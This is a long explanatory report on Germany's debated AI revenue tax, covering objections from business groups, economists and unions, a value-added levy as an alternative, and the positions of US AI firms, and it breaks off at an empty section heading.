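A firm that buys AI subscriptions for 20 employees at €30 a month each spends €7,200 a year. If its provider passed on a 3 percent tax in full, the firm would pay about €220 more. Few firms would probably give up on AI over that sum, since the time their staff spend learning to use it costs far more. The objection is stronger for a start-up that spends half its revenue on access to someone else's model. Its costs would rise by about 1.5 percent of revenue, which could be a large share of any profit.

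An exemption for small suppliers would do little for either firm if it buys from a large one. The government could help them more directly by how it spends the revenue. Wintergerst said in his May 2025 statement that all extra revenue from any new charges had to go back into the digital transformation of the economy and digital infrastructure. A tax that paid for AI training in small companies would meet that condition, and might speed up adoption more than the higher prices slowed it. Wildberger's version would not, because money for retraining carers and craftspeople would mostly bypass the companies introducing AI.

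### European AI companies

Cornelißen points out that an AI revenue tax would also hit the European AI companies that Wildberger had praised. This objection is probably the most awkward for Wildberger, who wants Germany to develop its own technology.

BVDW says a charge meant for a few large foreign platforms would eventually reach successful European companies too, because a lawmaker who wants to treat companies equally has to define the taxpayers by their revenue, business model or function. It expects the number of European companies affected to grow as media, retail and industrial companies become more digital. It adds that growing companies often have high sales and heavy investment but small margins or losses, so a charge on revenue would take money they need for expansion. BVDW therefore prefers internationally agreed taxes on profit.

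A threshold would address much of this objection, because limits as high as those in Austria's advertising tax would exempt almost every start-up. The law would still need to avoid a sudden jump in tax at the limit. If a 3 percent tax applied to all German AI sales once they passed €25 million, a company with sales of €30 million would owe €900,000. If the first €25 million were exempt for everyone, it would owe €150,000. Cornelißen proposes a similar sliding allowance for a different levy, on companies' value creation.

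Large European software companies are harder to protect. SAP, the German maker of business software, would exceed any plausible threshold, and it builds AI into products it sold long before language models existed. The tax office would have to decide how much of each product's price was AI revenue. Bitkom's paper raises the same problem for the digital economy as a whole. It cites a 2015 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which found that separating the digital economy from the rest of the economy for tax purposes would be difficult if not impossible.

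Governments have since taxed parts of the digital economy by listing particular services, such as online advertising. They could similarly tax chatbot subscriptions and paid access to models, but not software that merely contains a model. A narrower tax like this would be easier to collect, but it would raise less money and encourage companies to bundle their AI with other products.

This objection is also in some tension with the claim that customers will pay. If an AI company passes on the whole tax, it keeps its capital for investment, except for what it loses in sales because of the higher price. If competition prevents it from raising prices, it bears the cost itself. In practice the company and its customers would share the tax, and a small European provider would probably have to absorb more of it than a large American one whose customers find it hard to leave. That strengthens the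 case for an exemption, but because the tax is shared, the damage to customers and the damage to European start-ups cannot both be as large as the associations suggest.

### The existing burden on companies

Bitkom also objects to any new charge. It points out that the government took office promising to lower taxes and other charges on companies, and says a levy would raise the cost of doing business in Germany when it should fall. Wintergerst instead suggested cheaper electricity for data centres and lower value-added tax on device repairs. Wildberger made a similar point when he told the employers' conference that Germany had enough taxes.

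This is a reasonable objection to a higher total tax burden, but it has little to do with AI. The government could offset an AI revenue tax by lowering another tax by the same amount. Foreign providers would also pay much of the tax, and this would add to German companies' costs only if the providers raised their prices. For German companies that only buy AI, the complaint about the tax burden is therefore the same as the complaint about prices. The tax burden is a separate problem for German companies that sell AI, since they would owe the new tax on top of their existing ones.

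Bitkom's remark that investors need legal certainty and reliable taxes fits the October episode well. A founder deciding where to sell an AI product could not have calculated the tax from Wildberger's statements. A finished law with a clear threshold would cause less uncertainty, even if the founder disliked it.

### Who would have to benefit from the money

BVDW raises a legal objection that is relevant to Wildberger's idea. The government was considering using the digital levy to support the media, and BVDW doubts that the constitution allows this. If the state charges a group of companies a special levy rather than a tax, it must show that they have a particular responsibility for what the money pays for and that the spending clearly benefits them.

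An AI levy reserved for retraining would face the same test. The government could argue that AI companies are responsible for some of the job losses, although their customers decide whom to dismiss. It would be much harder to show that AI companies benefit when an office clerk retrains as a carer, which was Wildberger's example. Training more people to work with AI would be easier to defend. An ordinary tax would avoid the test but would not by itself reserve the money for retraining.

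## What did economists say, and would a tax on AI revenue work?

The experts the news site ntv questioned on 14 October, the day after Wildberger's interview, rejected an AI tax. They said it would fail to address the cause of the welfare state's funding problem, threaten mid-sized firms and stifle Germany's competitiveness. There is no known statement by an economist in favour of Wildberger's AI revenue tax, although a magazine editor argued for a tax on automation. A tax of a few percent on a short list of AI services could probably raise some money for retraining. It would raise far too little to rescue social insurance and would do almost nothing to stop firms from replacing workers with AI.

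### What the experts said

In an article for ntv, Kipper asks how social insurance will be funded if algorithms take over more and more work. The experts' answer, given in the line above the headline, is that an AI tax "will not save the welfare state". The article's summary attributes the three objections to unnamed experts as a group, so it is unclear whether each of them holds all three.

But Wildberger wanted money to help people change jobs, which is a smaller and more temporary task than funding pensions and health care. He had not promised to save the welfare state. The criticism applies better to the SPD's September paper, which called for new sources of income for social security.

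On the morning of 13 October, ntv reported Wildberger's remark alongside comments by Marcel Fratzscher, president of the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW) in Berlin, who called for more state control and warned of a "threat to our existence". Fratzscher was probably not responding to Wildberger, since he was talking about control, not tax, and the report went online at 07:12, little more than an hour after the first agency report on the interview.

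Fratzscher also seems to have held this view before October. DIW Berlin's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist zu gefährlich für ein paar Superreiche* ("Artificial intelligence is too dangerous for a few super-rich people"), a commentary illustrated with his portrait, was online by late September. It argues that governments are often right to leave important tasks to private companies, but can no longer do so with a technology as powerful as AI. Someone who believes this might well support a tax on the owners of AI companies, but it is a more direct argument for licensing, supervision or public ownership. Fratzscher's opinion of an AI revenue tax is unknown.

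The clearest disagreement among people who want large companies to pay more came in November in *Debatte* (Jirmann and Hauser, 2026), a pair of opposing articles in the economics magazine Surplus on whether Germany needs an AI tax. Julia Jirmann, a tax specialist at the campaign group Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit (Tax Justice Network Germany), thinks an AI tax misses the problem. She would prefer effective international rules against profit shifting, an excess-profits tax and a tax on billionaires. Max Hauser, an editor at the magazine, supports an AI tax if it is understood as a tax on automation.

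Neither Jirmann nor Hauser defends the tax that Wildberger described. Jirmann would tax high profits and large fortunes wherever they come from, and Hauser would tax the replacement of human work. According to the magazine's introduction, which does not quote him, Finance Minister Klingbeil wants the proposals examined. This is the only known indication of his position.

Similar arguments had come up in the pension debate before Wildberger spoke. *Eine Rentenreform ohne den Faktor KI ist nicht zu Ende gedacht* (2026) ("A pension reform without the AI factor is not thought through"), by the financial services company MLP, reports the objections that a tax on AI tools would slow innovation and that nobody can cleanly separate or value AI applications. MLP concedes that the critics have a point, but it expects AI to affect employment so strongly that funding social insurance from wages alone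 will probably no longer fit the economy. MLP advises clients on private pensions, so it has a commercial interest in doubts about the state system, but many people without that interest share the concern.

### Would the tax miss the cause?

The experts are right about the welfare state, mainly because of the amounts involved. Germany's social insurance is short of money largely because the population is ageing. The large generation born in the late 1950s and the 1960s is retiring, so fewer workers pay for more pensions, and older people need more health and long-term care. This would be happening without AI, but AI will add to the shortfall if it reduces the total that firms pay in wages.

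The federal budget alone pays the pension system more than €100 billion a year. A 3 percent tax would raise even €10 billion only if AI sales in Germany reached about €333 billion. Actual sales there are far lower. OpenAI, one of the largest sellers, took in about $10 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

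Retraining is cheaper. As an invented example, suppose companies sell €10 billion of AI services a year in Germany and retraining one person costs €20,000. A 3 percent tax would raise €300 million a year, enough to retrain 15,000 people. That would be useful if AI displaced workers slowly, but if a million people needed new occupations within a few years, retraining them would cost €20 billion and the tax would cover only a small part of it.

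The objection about competitiveness is weaker than the one about the welfare state. A tax on sales in Germany would treat German and American providers alike, and it would not apply to German providers' sales abroad. German companies that buy AI could still be at a disadvantage to foreign competitors that buy it untaxed, but probably only a small one. If AI services made up 2 percent of an exporter's costs and their price rose by 3 percent, its total costs would rise by 0.06 percent. Movements in exchange rates or electricity prices change exporters' costs much more.

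Competitiveness matters more for where companies build data centres and develop models. The Wirtschaftsrat, a business association close to the CDU, made this point in *Künstliche Intelligenz, digitale Wertschöpfung und die Zukunft der Lohnarbeit* and argued that such investment would also strengthen the basis of public finances. But a tax on sales to German customers gives a company little reason to put its data centre elsewhere, because it would owe the same amount if it served those customers from Norway.

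### What counts as AI revenue?

A tax law has to specify which invoices an accountant should include. The permanent dispute that Cornelißen expects would be more serious for some products than for others.

A chatbot subscription is the easiest case. The customer pays for access to a model, so the whole price is AI revenue, and the provider already has to know which country a private customer lives in to charge German value-added tax. But Google sells subscriptions that combine its Gemini model with online storage, and a provider may earn money from a free chatbot through advertising. The law could count a fixed share of the price of a mixed subscription as AI revenue and explicitly tax advertising shown next to chatbot answers.

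AI revenue is much harder to identify in office software. In January 2025 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its office subscriptions for private customers and raised the US price of the personal plan from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. A 3 percent tax would come to 9 cents a month if only the extra $3 counted as AI revenue, or 30 cents if the whole subscription counted because it contains AI.

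The price difference is a sensible measure as long as the company also sells a version without AI. But the company sets both prices, so it could report hardly any AI revenue by making them almost equal, or it could stop selling the plain version. The tax office would then have to estimate the AI share another way, such as from the cost of running the model or how often customers use it. A company could lower a cost-based estimate by reporting low computing costs, and a usage-based estimate would require data that only the company has. Taxing the full price would avoid the estimate, but it would also tax word processors and spreadsheets, which people were buying long before Copilot.

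The third case is a machine maker that uses AI internally, for example to plan production and answer customers' emails. It sells machines, so under an ordinary reading it has no AI revenue. If it buys access to a model, the provider owes the tax. If it runs a free model on its own computers, nobody has sold any AI, so nobody owes the tax, even if the company replaces just as many clerks. A tax on AI revenue would therefore give large firms, which can afford their own computers and specialists, a small reason to stop buying AI from others.

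Under the broader reading of Wildberger's sentence, the tax would apply to everything a company earns with the help of AI. If the company sells €50 million of machines and AI saves it €200,000 in office costs, a 3 percent tax on its revenue would be €1.5 million, so any sensible manager would give up the AI. The law could tax only the part of revenue due to AI, but neither the company nor the tax office could work out how many machines the company would have sold without AI.

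A tax on AI revenue would also fall more heavily on products that contain another company's AI. Suppose a start-up pays €40 for access to a large model and sells the finished service for €100. Under a 3 percent tax on every AI sale, the model's developer owes €1.20 and the start-up €3, a total of €4.20. A corporation that develops its own model and sells the same service for the same price owes only €3. So the tax would favour corporations that develop both the model and the service, which are mostly the very large ones Wildberger's critics on the left want to tax.

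Value-added tax avoids this because each business deducts the tax it has paid on its purchases. An AI revenue tax could allow the same deduction. Alternatively, it could apply only to sales of model access, but then the tax office would have to estimate a price for models that companies use in their own products.

A narrow tax on chatbot subscriptions and model access is therefore feasible, but it would miss a growing share of AI revenue as companies build models into ordinary software. The difficulty of defining AI revenue is a good reason not to rely on the tax for a large and lasting income, but a weaker reason not to try it.

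### A tax on revenue compared with a tax on profit

No one in the government has proposed a rate, so the following example uses invented figures for a company with €100 million of AI revenue in Germany and three possible results for the year. The profit tax is 30 percent, close to the combined rate of corporation tax, solidarity surcharge and trade tax that German companies now pay.

| Result for the year | AI revenue tax at 3% | Revenue tax as a share of profit | Profit tax at 30% |
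|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of €40 million | €3 million | 7.5% | €12 million |
| Profit of €10 million | €3 million | 30% | €3 million |
| Loss of €10 million | €3 million | No profit to compare | Nothing |

The revenue tax would fall most heavily on companies with the lowest profit margins. It would take only a small share of the profit of a software firm with a 40 percent margin, while a young company selling at a loss would have to pay it from its investors' money or its savings.

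In practice, the profitable companies would owe both taxes, so even a low revenue tax can add a lot to the burden on a business with thin margins. If they could deduct the revenue tax as a business cost, the company with a €10 million profit would pay €3 million on its revenue and €2.1 million on the remaining €7 million, or 51 percent of its original profit. The company with a €40 million profit would pay €14.1 million in total, or about 35 percent.

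Even so, governments consider taxing revenue because a profit tax raises nothing from a company that is losing money. The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, on revenue of about $10 billion. German law also lets companies set past losses against much of their later profit, so a loss-making company would pay little profit tax for some time after it became profitable.

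Germany would also have trouble collecting a profit tax from OpenAI once the company became profitable. OpenAI sells to European customers through an Irish company, and a country can normally tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has an office or other permanent presence there, and then only the profit attributable to that presence. A tax on sales to German customers would not have this problem.

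But it would not raise much from OpenAI either. If 4 percent (another invented figure) of OpenAI's revenue came from Germany, its German sales that quarter would have been $400 million and the tax $12 million. That would have been too little to threaten a company losing $10.9 billion or to pay for much retraining.

OpenAI is also not typical of companies that earn money from AI. Microsoft and Google are very profitable, and so is Nvidia, which makes many of the chips that AI companies buy. A tax on the sale of AI services would apply to OpenAI but not to Nvidia, even though Nvidia is the one currently making profits. Jirmann's excess-profits tax would do the reverse, if the international rules she also wants let Germany tax some of Nvidia's profits. She is right that such a tax better matches companies' ability to pay. The main practical advantage of a revenue tax is that Germany can introduce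 it without waiting for those rules.

### Who would bear the tax?

The share of the tax that a provider can pass on to its customers depends on how strongly both sides respond to price. In a competitive market, economists estimate this share from the percentage by which buyers purchase less when the price rises by 1 percent and the percentage by which sellers offer more. Buyers bear roughly the second percentage divided by the sum of both.

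Suppose a €100 service carries a €3 tax, and sellers offer 1 percent more when the price rises by 1 percent. Customers with few alternatives might buy only 0.25 percent less for the same price rise. They would bear 1 divided by 1.25, or 80 percent, of the tax, which is €2.40. Customers who can easily switch to an untaxed service, or do without, might buy 4 percent less. They would bear 20 percent, or 60 cents, and the provider would absorb the rest.

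Switching chatbots helps a company less if every provider owes the same tax, because both prices will include it. To avoid the tax, the company would need an untaxed alternative.

Germany's size also affects who bears the tax. A provider with a limited number of chips can use them for customers in other countries if German sales become less attractive. Sellers therefore respond strongly to the price they get in Germany, which pushes more of the tax onto German customers. But companies such as OpenAI already sell at a loss to win customers, and their investors might accept a slightly bigger loss for a few years. Investors would be less willing to do so once they expected a profit.

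Mid-sized companies, which ntv's experts were worried about, would probably bear a good part of the tax, since many of them depend on one or two large software suppliers and lack the staff to run a model themselves. But "threatens" seems too strong for a tax of 3 percent, unless a company resells AI or the law taxes everything it earns with AI's help.

### Paying for retraining or slowing automation

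Bill Gates, whose proposal prompted Wildberger's remark, has called for taxes on robots and AI for years, as SecurityDog notes. In a 2017 interview with the news site Quartz, he said that the state taxes the income of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, and that it should tax a robot at a similar level for doing the same work. Gates was willing to slow automation somewhat. He also wanted the tax revenue to fund work that needs people, such as caring for the elderly and helping children in schools.

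Gates wanted both to raise money and to slow automation, and Wildberger adopted only the first aim. The two aims conflict to some extent. If a tax persuades a firm to keep its workers, the firm buys less AI and the state collects less from it. A tax meant to raise money should therefore have a rate low enough to leave most firms' decisions unchanged, which would be too low to protect many jobs.

A 3 percent tax on AI revenue is much too low to remove the saving from replacing a worker with AI. Suppose an AI service costs €10,000 a year and does the work of a clerk who earns €40,000, or about €48,400 with the employer's contributions. To remove the saving, the tax would have to take about 79 percent of the provider's revenue. No government would adopt that rate, and it would raise the price of AI equally for a hospital that uses it to help nurses and an insurer that uses it to replace clerks.

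Gates's version is much stronger because it is based on the worker's taxes rather than the price of the AI service. Employer and employee together pay about €16,800 a year in social insurance contributions on the clerk's job. A charge that replaced only these contributions would be more than fifty times what the 3 percent tax collects on the AI service. Taxing revenue to pay for retraining also has a weakness. If competition cuts the price of the AI service to €1,000, the tax brings in only about €30, but the clerk needs a new job just as much as before.

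Gates's idea is hard to apply because it is difficult to count the workers a machine replaces. A welding robot may take over one person's work, but a language model may do a tenth of the work of thirty people, and a growing company may use it instead of hiring anyone. The state could instead charge firms that reduce their staff, which is one way to design the automation tax Hauser favours. Cornelißen objects that this would only slow the cuts. After a few years, the smaller workforce would become the normal level and the firm would stop paying. A start-up that had few staff from the beginning would never pay the charge.

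A government that wants to slow automation could more easily stop encouraging it. South Korea reduced a tax break for investment in automation in 2017, and newspapers called this the world's first robot tax. Germany did the opposite in 2025 by letting companies write off up to 30 percent a year on machines they buy by the end of 2027. This lowers their taxes in the first years and makes a new machine somewhat cheaper compared with a worker. The coalition is unlikely to remove the rule because it wants more investment, but removing it would not require defining AI. Germany could also make workers cheaper by lowering contributions on wages and replacing the money with other revenue, such as a value-added levy.

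### Research on taxing AI

Economists have a standard argument against taxing what businesses use in production. In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971), Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that under certain conditions a government should tax what consumers buy, but not what businesses buy from each other. If it taxes a tool, firms switch to a more wasteful way of making the same product, which leaves less for everyone. An AI revenue tax would fall partly on households and partly on businesses that use AI as a tool, so this argument counts against it.

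In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish two stages in what happens to public finances if AI takes over most human work. At first, wages shrink as a source of tax, but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so consumption taxes can become the main source of revenue. Later, autonomous AI systems might produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources themselves. Taxing human consumption would then no longer be enough, and governments would have to tax the AI systems more directly.

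Germany is at most at the start of the first stage, and it already has a large consumption tax. A private customer who pays €23.80 a month for a chatbot pays €3.80 of that in value-added tax. A 3 percent AI revenue tax on the remaining €20 would add 60 cents. If the aim is only to replace lost wage tax, a small increase in value-added tax would raise far more, without disputes over what counts as AI. But it would take a larger share of income from poorer households, who spend most of what they earn, and it would not make AI companies in particular contribute, which is usually important to politicians who want to tax AI.

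Some research also supports a tax on automation, under quite specific conditions. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, models an economy in which older workers in routine jobs cannot move to other occupations. A tax on robots keeps up demand for these workers, and the government has no other way to help them as well. The best policy in the model is to tax robots while these workers are employed and stop once they have retired, because younger people have by then chosen other jobs.

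The model is about robots and assumes that retraining does not work, whereas Wildberger is counting on it. Successful retraining would weaken the case for slowing automation, and the state would mainly need money for courses. If retraining fails, a tax would help most in the early years, while many people still have jobs that AI can do. Wildberger would consider a tax only after AI had brought growth, and by then many of those people might already have lost their jobs.

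## What did unions say, and what would a levy on value added change?

As far as is known, the union federation DGB, ver.di and IG Metall have not responded directly to Wildberger, and it is unclear whether IGBCE or the Hans Böckler Foundation commented. Unions and their researchers have long discussed the related problem that Germany funds social insurance mainly from wages. A levy on value added would base the employers' share on profits as well as wages, which would shift costs from firms with many employees to firms with few. It would also not require a legal definition of AI. But the levy would largely miss companies that sell AI to Germany from abroad, and in its usual form it would raise no extra money for retraining.

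### What the unions want

The DGB is the umbrella organisation for eight unions, including ver.di (services), IG Metall (metalworking and engineering) and IGBCE (mining, chemicals and energy). DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a special issue of its newsletter, appeared in February 2026, eight months before Wildberger's interview. DGB chair Yasmin Fahimi said that AI had arrived in German companies but that they often introduced it in a problematic way. The DGB called for clear new rules, including on co-determination, the right of employees' representatives to take part in certain company decisions. It also noted that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees were rare. This general position on AI at work concerns control more than tax.

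The DGB also has a general tax plan, which the Bavarian business association vbw (2026) summarised critically in June. The DGB would raise corporation tax from 15 to 25 percent and replace the flat tax on dividends and other capital income with ordinary income tax rates. The plan would tax AI profits more heavily, along with all other profits, but only those that companies report in Germany.

Three weeks after the interview, ver.di called for more independence from AI makers in the United States and China, according to the agency report *Verdi-Chef will eigene europäische KI-Entwicklung* (2026). This is close to Wildberger's wish for home-grown technology, but it is also a general position.

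In 2000 the Hans Böckler Foundation, the unions' research foundation, commissioned a study from the consultancy Prognos on new ways to fund pensions, which examined the value-added levy in some detail. *Wertschöpfungsabgabe im Kontext der Sozialversicherungssysteme* (2025), a literature survey by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), lists this study and a 2018 article on basic income from the foundation's journal. The article played down the levy as merely a different basis for charging contributions.

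### Why social insurance depends on wages

Employers pay roughly half of the 42 percent in contributions, according to Cornelißen, and save that half when they automate a job. The insurance funds lose more, since they also lose the employee's half. If an employee who earns €50,000 loses her job to software and finds no other, the funds lose about €21,000 a year and also have to pay her unemployment benefit. If she finds a new job at the same wage, they lose nothing in the long run. The funds' income therefore depends on total wages below the contribution ceilings, which AI could leave unchanged even if it eliminated many existing jobs.

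In Austria, which funds social insurance in a similar way, the value created by the private sector grew by 23 percent between 2000 and 2005, while wages and salaries grew by only 16 percent. A value-added levy introduced in 2000 would have raised €900 million more than the charges on wages did. In *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe als alternatives Instrument zur Finanzierung der sozialen Sicherung*, Schratzenstaller, Bach and colleagues (2016) cite these figures from an earlier Austrian study but warn that such calculations are of little help in predicting the future. They saw no decline in the number of insured jobs in Austria at the time.

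The CDU-linked Wirtschaftsrat shares the concern in the SPD's September paper. In August 2026 it warned of AI's possible consequences for the funding of the state and social insurance, according to the agency report *CDU-Wirtschaftsrat fürchtet Folgen von KI für Sozialstaat* (2026).

### How the levy would work

A firm's value added is what it sells minus what it buys from other firms, or roughly its wages plus its profit. The levy would replace the employer's half of the contributions with a percentage of this larger amount, and employees would still pay their half out of their wages.

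Suppose two firms each create €10 million of value. One employs many people and makes a modest profit, and the other does the reverse.

| | Many employees | Few employees |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | €8 million | €2 million |
| Profit before employer's contributions | €2 million | €8 million |
| Contributions today, at 21% of wages | €1.68 million | €0.42 million |
| Levy at 10.5% of value added | €1.05 million | €1.05 million |
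| Change | −€0.63 million | +€0.63 million |

The two firms together pay €2.1 million either way. The rate on value added can be half the rate on wages because the firms' combined value added, €20 million, is twice their combined wages. The switch nearly triples the first firm's profit after the charge, from €320,000 to €950,000, and lowers the second firm's by about 8 percent, from €7.58 million to €6.95 million.

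The example leaves out interest, rent, the wear of machines and the ceilings on contributions, and it assumes that neither firm changes its behaviour. Because of the ceilings, an employer in 2026 pays about €18,000 in contributions for a software engineer on €200,000, or 9 percent of the salary. The levy would have no ceiling, so at 10.5 percent the employer would owe €21,000 on the salary alone. An AI developer with a small, very well-paid staff could therefore pay more under the levy, even before it made a profit.

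The levy would also reduce what a firm gains from automating. Suppose the first firm replaces €1 million of wages with AI software that costs €400,000 a year. Today its contributions would fall by €210,000. Under the levy they would fall by only €42,000, because its value added would shrink only by the €400,000 it pays for the software. The firm would still save €600,000 on the work itself, so most of the incentive to automate would remain.

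Cornelißen gives the example of a law firm that replaces clerks with software. Part of the value added moves to software companies, model developers and data centres, which pay the levy instead if they are in Germany. If the law firm buys its AI from a company in Ireland or California, that value falls outside the German tax base and the levy doesn't apply. Schratzenstaller and colleagues explain that such a levy applies where firms produce, whereas value-added tax applies where customers buy. This leaves a large gap for AI, because many of the leading models come from abroad.

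### From the "machine tax" to the present

The Social Democratic labour minister Herbert Ehrenberg started the German debate about a levy on value added in the late 1970s, when wages were beginning to shrink as a share of national income. Newspapers and politicians called it a *Maschinensteuer*, or machine tax. The name was effective but misleading, since the levy would be charged on wages and profits rather than on machines. Austria's social affairs minister, Alfred Dallinger, took up the idea in 1983, and Austrians have argued about it ever since.

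Germany once had a similar tax. Its trade tax applied to a firm's total wages as well as its profits, but parliament voted in 1978 to abolish the wage part. In a paper first published in 2017, the Austrian research institute EcoAustria (2024) describes today's trade tax as a relic of a former value-added levy. It gives Italy's regional tax IRAP, which applies in principle to profits, interest and staff costs, as a modern example. When Italy introduced IRAP in 1998, it abolished employers' health contributions, among other charges. But since 2015 companies have been able to deduct the cost of permanent staff, so Italy has moved some way back towards taxing profits alone.

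In the 1980s, several German legal scholars thought the constitution did not allow a levy on value added, because they regarded it as a tax that fitted none of the types the constitution lists. But in a 1987 ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted "social insurance" broadly enough to make publishers and galleries pay towards the social insurance of self-employed artists. In *Einführung einer Wertschöpfungsabgabe zur Finanzierung der Sozialversicherung* (2025), the Bundestag's research service therefore considers the scholars' objection probably outdated.

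Replacing the employer's half of pension contributions with a levy on profits would probably also weaken the constitutional protection of pension claims. The constitution protects these claims as property partly because the employer's contributions count as the employee's own effort, and a levy on profits has no such connection with a particular employee. The research service leaves open whether this would go too far, since it depends on the details of the law.

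The economist Bert Rürup argued for the levy in 1987. He and a co-author later calculated that switching to it could benefit the economy as a whole, and described it as an option if digitalisation eliminated many jobs. The labour ministry commissioned the government's main assessment of the levy, which was published in 2017, before ChatGPT's release. It projected higher employment in the short run but possible harm to competitiveness and growth later. In 2025 the ministry told parliament's research service that it knew of no important new findings since then.

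### Objections and replies

The levy's biggest risk is to investment, and that risk depends partly on whether the levy applies to gross or net value added. Gross value added includes depreciation, the yearly loss in value of machines and buildings. If a firm writes off a €1 million machine over ten years, a gross levy of 10.5 percent costs it €10,500 a year, or about a tenth of the machine's price in total. The burden can fall unevenly across industries. According to an Austrian calculation for 2005, replacing all employers' contributions and payroll taxes with a gross levy would have raised the energy industry's burden from 6.8 to 11.6 percent of its value added and cut its operating surplus by about a third.

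The net version excludes depreciation, so it avoids this charge on equipment but still applies to the profit the equipment earns. Supporters of the levy can also reply that the present system already favours machines over employees. In *Wertschöpfungsabgabe als Alternative zu lohnbezogenen Dienstgeberbeiträgen zum Familienlastenausgleichsfonds*, Breuss, Schebeck and Walterskirchen expected that switching one Austrian employer contribution from wages to value added would slightly speed up employment growth in labour-intensive firms over the long run.

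Schratzenstaller and colleagues think the levy's net effect could be positive or negative, depending on how strongly firms respond. They cite a German simulation from 1985 that predicted harm in the long run, and contrast it with the Böckler Foundation's study of 2000, which tended to find more jobs. This uncertainty is a good reason to begin with one small contribution, as most Austrian proposals do, and not to promise that the levy will create jobs.

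EcoAustria objects that the levy would put domestic goods at a disadvantage to imports at home and foreign competitors abroad. Today's contributions do the same, since a German manufacturer pays them and a foreign one does not. If the total stays the same, the switch only redistributes the disadvantage among German firms. A highly automated chemical plant would probably lose. Mechanical engineering, one of Germany's largest export industries, might gain, since Breuss and colleagues count it among the labour-intensive industries that the Austrian switch would favour.

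The objection about profits is harder to answer. A company can move profit abroad more easily than wages, by paying a foreign parent for the use of software or a brand. If the second firm in the table paid its foreign parent €4 million a year in licence fees, its value added would fall from €10 million to €6 million and its levy from €1.05 million to €630,000. Profitable companies with few staff, which the levy is supposed to reach, are best placed to do this.

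Cornelißen would respond by averaging profits over several years and measuring them for whole corporate groups. Averaging helps when companies shift profits between years, but not when they pay a permanent licence fee. Measuring a group's foreign value added does not in itself entitle Germany to impose a levy on it. Adding part of the licence fees back to the taxable amount would help more. German trade tax already does this with some financing costs, and Schratzenstaller and colleagues suggest it as a model. Adding back fees would also let the levy cover some payments for foreign AI, although officials would then have to separate licences from ordinary services.

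Small businesses have a different complaint. A self-employed plumber would owe the levy on her profit, which is largely her own pay and also has to fund her pension. An allowance can solve most of this. Cornelißen sensibly would not tie it to the number of employees, since a law firm that cut its staff from 60 to 20 by automating might then become exempt. He also suggests a higher rate for firms with high profits and low staff costs, which is less convincing because a wind farm has few employees and may be very profitable without using any AI.

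### Compared with an AI revenue tax

An AI revenue tax would reach foreign sellers of AI, whereas the levy would fall on nearly every profitable firm in Germany above the allowance, whether or not it used AI. The levy would disappoint politicians who want large American technology companies to pay more, because those companies would pay only on their German staff and on the profit their German subsidiaries reported.

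The levy would help young German AI companies, though. A start-up with €10 million in sales, €8 million in wages and a loss of €5 million before employer's contributions would have value added of only €3 million. It would owe a levy of €315,000 instead of contributions of €1.68 million (or somewhat less than €1.68 million if the ceilings applied). A 3 percent AI revenue tax would add €300,000 to what it pays now.

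The levy is also easier to measure, because companies already record wages and profits and no one has to decide which part of a software package is AI. MLP prefers a cautious widening of the contribution base for much the same reason. The levy would still be more work than today's system. Employers know their wages every month but their profits only after the year ends, so they would have to make advance payments and settle the difference later. Banks would need special rules, because interest income makes their value added negative under the usual method.

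A levy that only replaces existing contributions would raise no extra money for retraining. It might protect existing courses, because unemployment insurance, which pays for much of the retraining of unemployed people in Germany, would depend less on wages. New programmes would need a levy on top of the present contributions, the second model that the research service describes, and employers would then pay more in total. German firms and public bodies create roughly €4 trillion of value a year, so a levy of 0.1 percent could raise up to €4 billion before exemptions. A 3 percent tax on AI revenue would need about €133 billion of AI sales in Germany to raise the same amount.

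## How did US AI companies and the US government respond?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have commented on Wildberger's idea. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published ideas for taxing AI or its gains, mainly in the United States, and Anthropic's chief executive has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models. This does not mean they would support a tax charged by a single European country. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital taxes. An AI revenue tax would probably provoke the same threat, which would be serious for Germany because it exports so much to the United States.

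### Who would pay, and who has commented

It is unclear whether Meta, Amazon, the American Chamber of Commerce in Germany or CCIA, a technology trade group, responded to Wildberger. The other companies' silence is weak evidence of their views, because he had set the tax aside within hours and they had little reason to argue publicly against a proposal that had no rate or date.

American companies would probably owe most of an AI revenue tax because they sell the most widely used chatbots and many of the models that German software firms build into their products. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. There is no reliable figure for American companies' combined share of AI sales in Germany.

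A high revenue threshold would increase that share. France's digital tax, for example, applies only to companies with annual revenue above €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France, according to TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax*. With similar limits in Germany, American corporations would pay most of the tax.

### What OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI published a policy paper in April 2026 that recommends taxing capital more heavily because AI may shift income away from wages. The passage quoted by Fortune (2026) lists higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns", and suggests exploring "taxes related to automated labor". OpenAI's web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

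Most of these taxes would cost OpenAI little at present. It is losing money, so it would owe no corporate income tax and presumably no tax on sustained returns. Shareholders pay capital gains taxes, and OpenAI's customers might pay taxes on automated labour. However, OpenAI would owe an AI revenue tax from its first taxable sale.

Germany would also collect little from the taxes OpenAI listed, since it cannot tax most of a foreign company's profit or the capital gains of investors in California.

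The Decoder reports that the paper also recommends a public wealth fund that would distribute the proceeds of AI growth to citizens. OpenAI left open how to finance it. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a public stake in the company with Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Altman agreed that the public should have a stake. A stake held by the American public would not help German workers who need retraining unless Germany bought shares of its own.

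### What Anthropic has proposed

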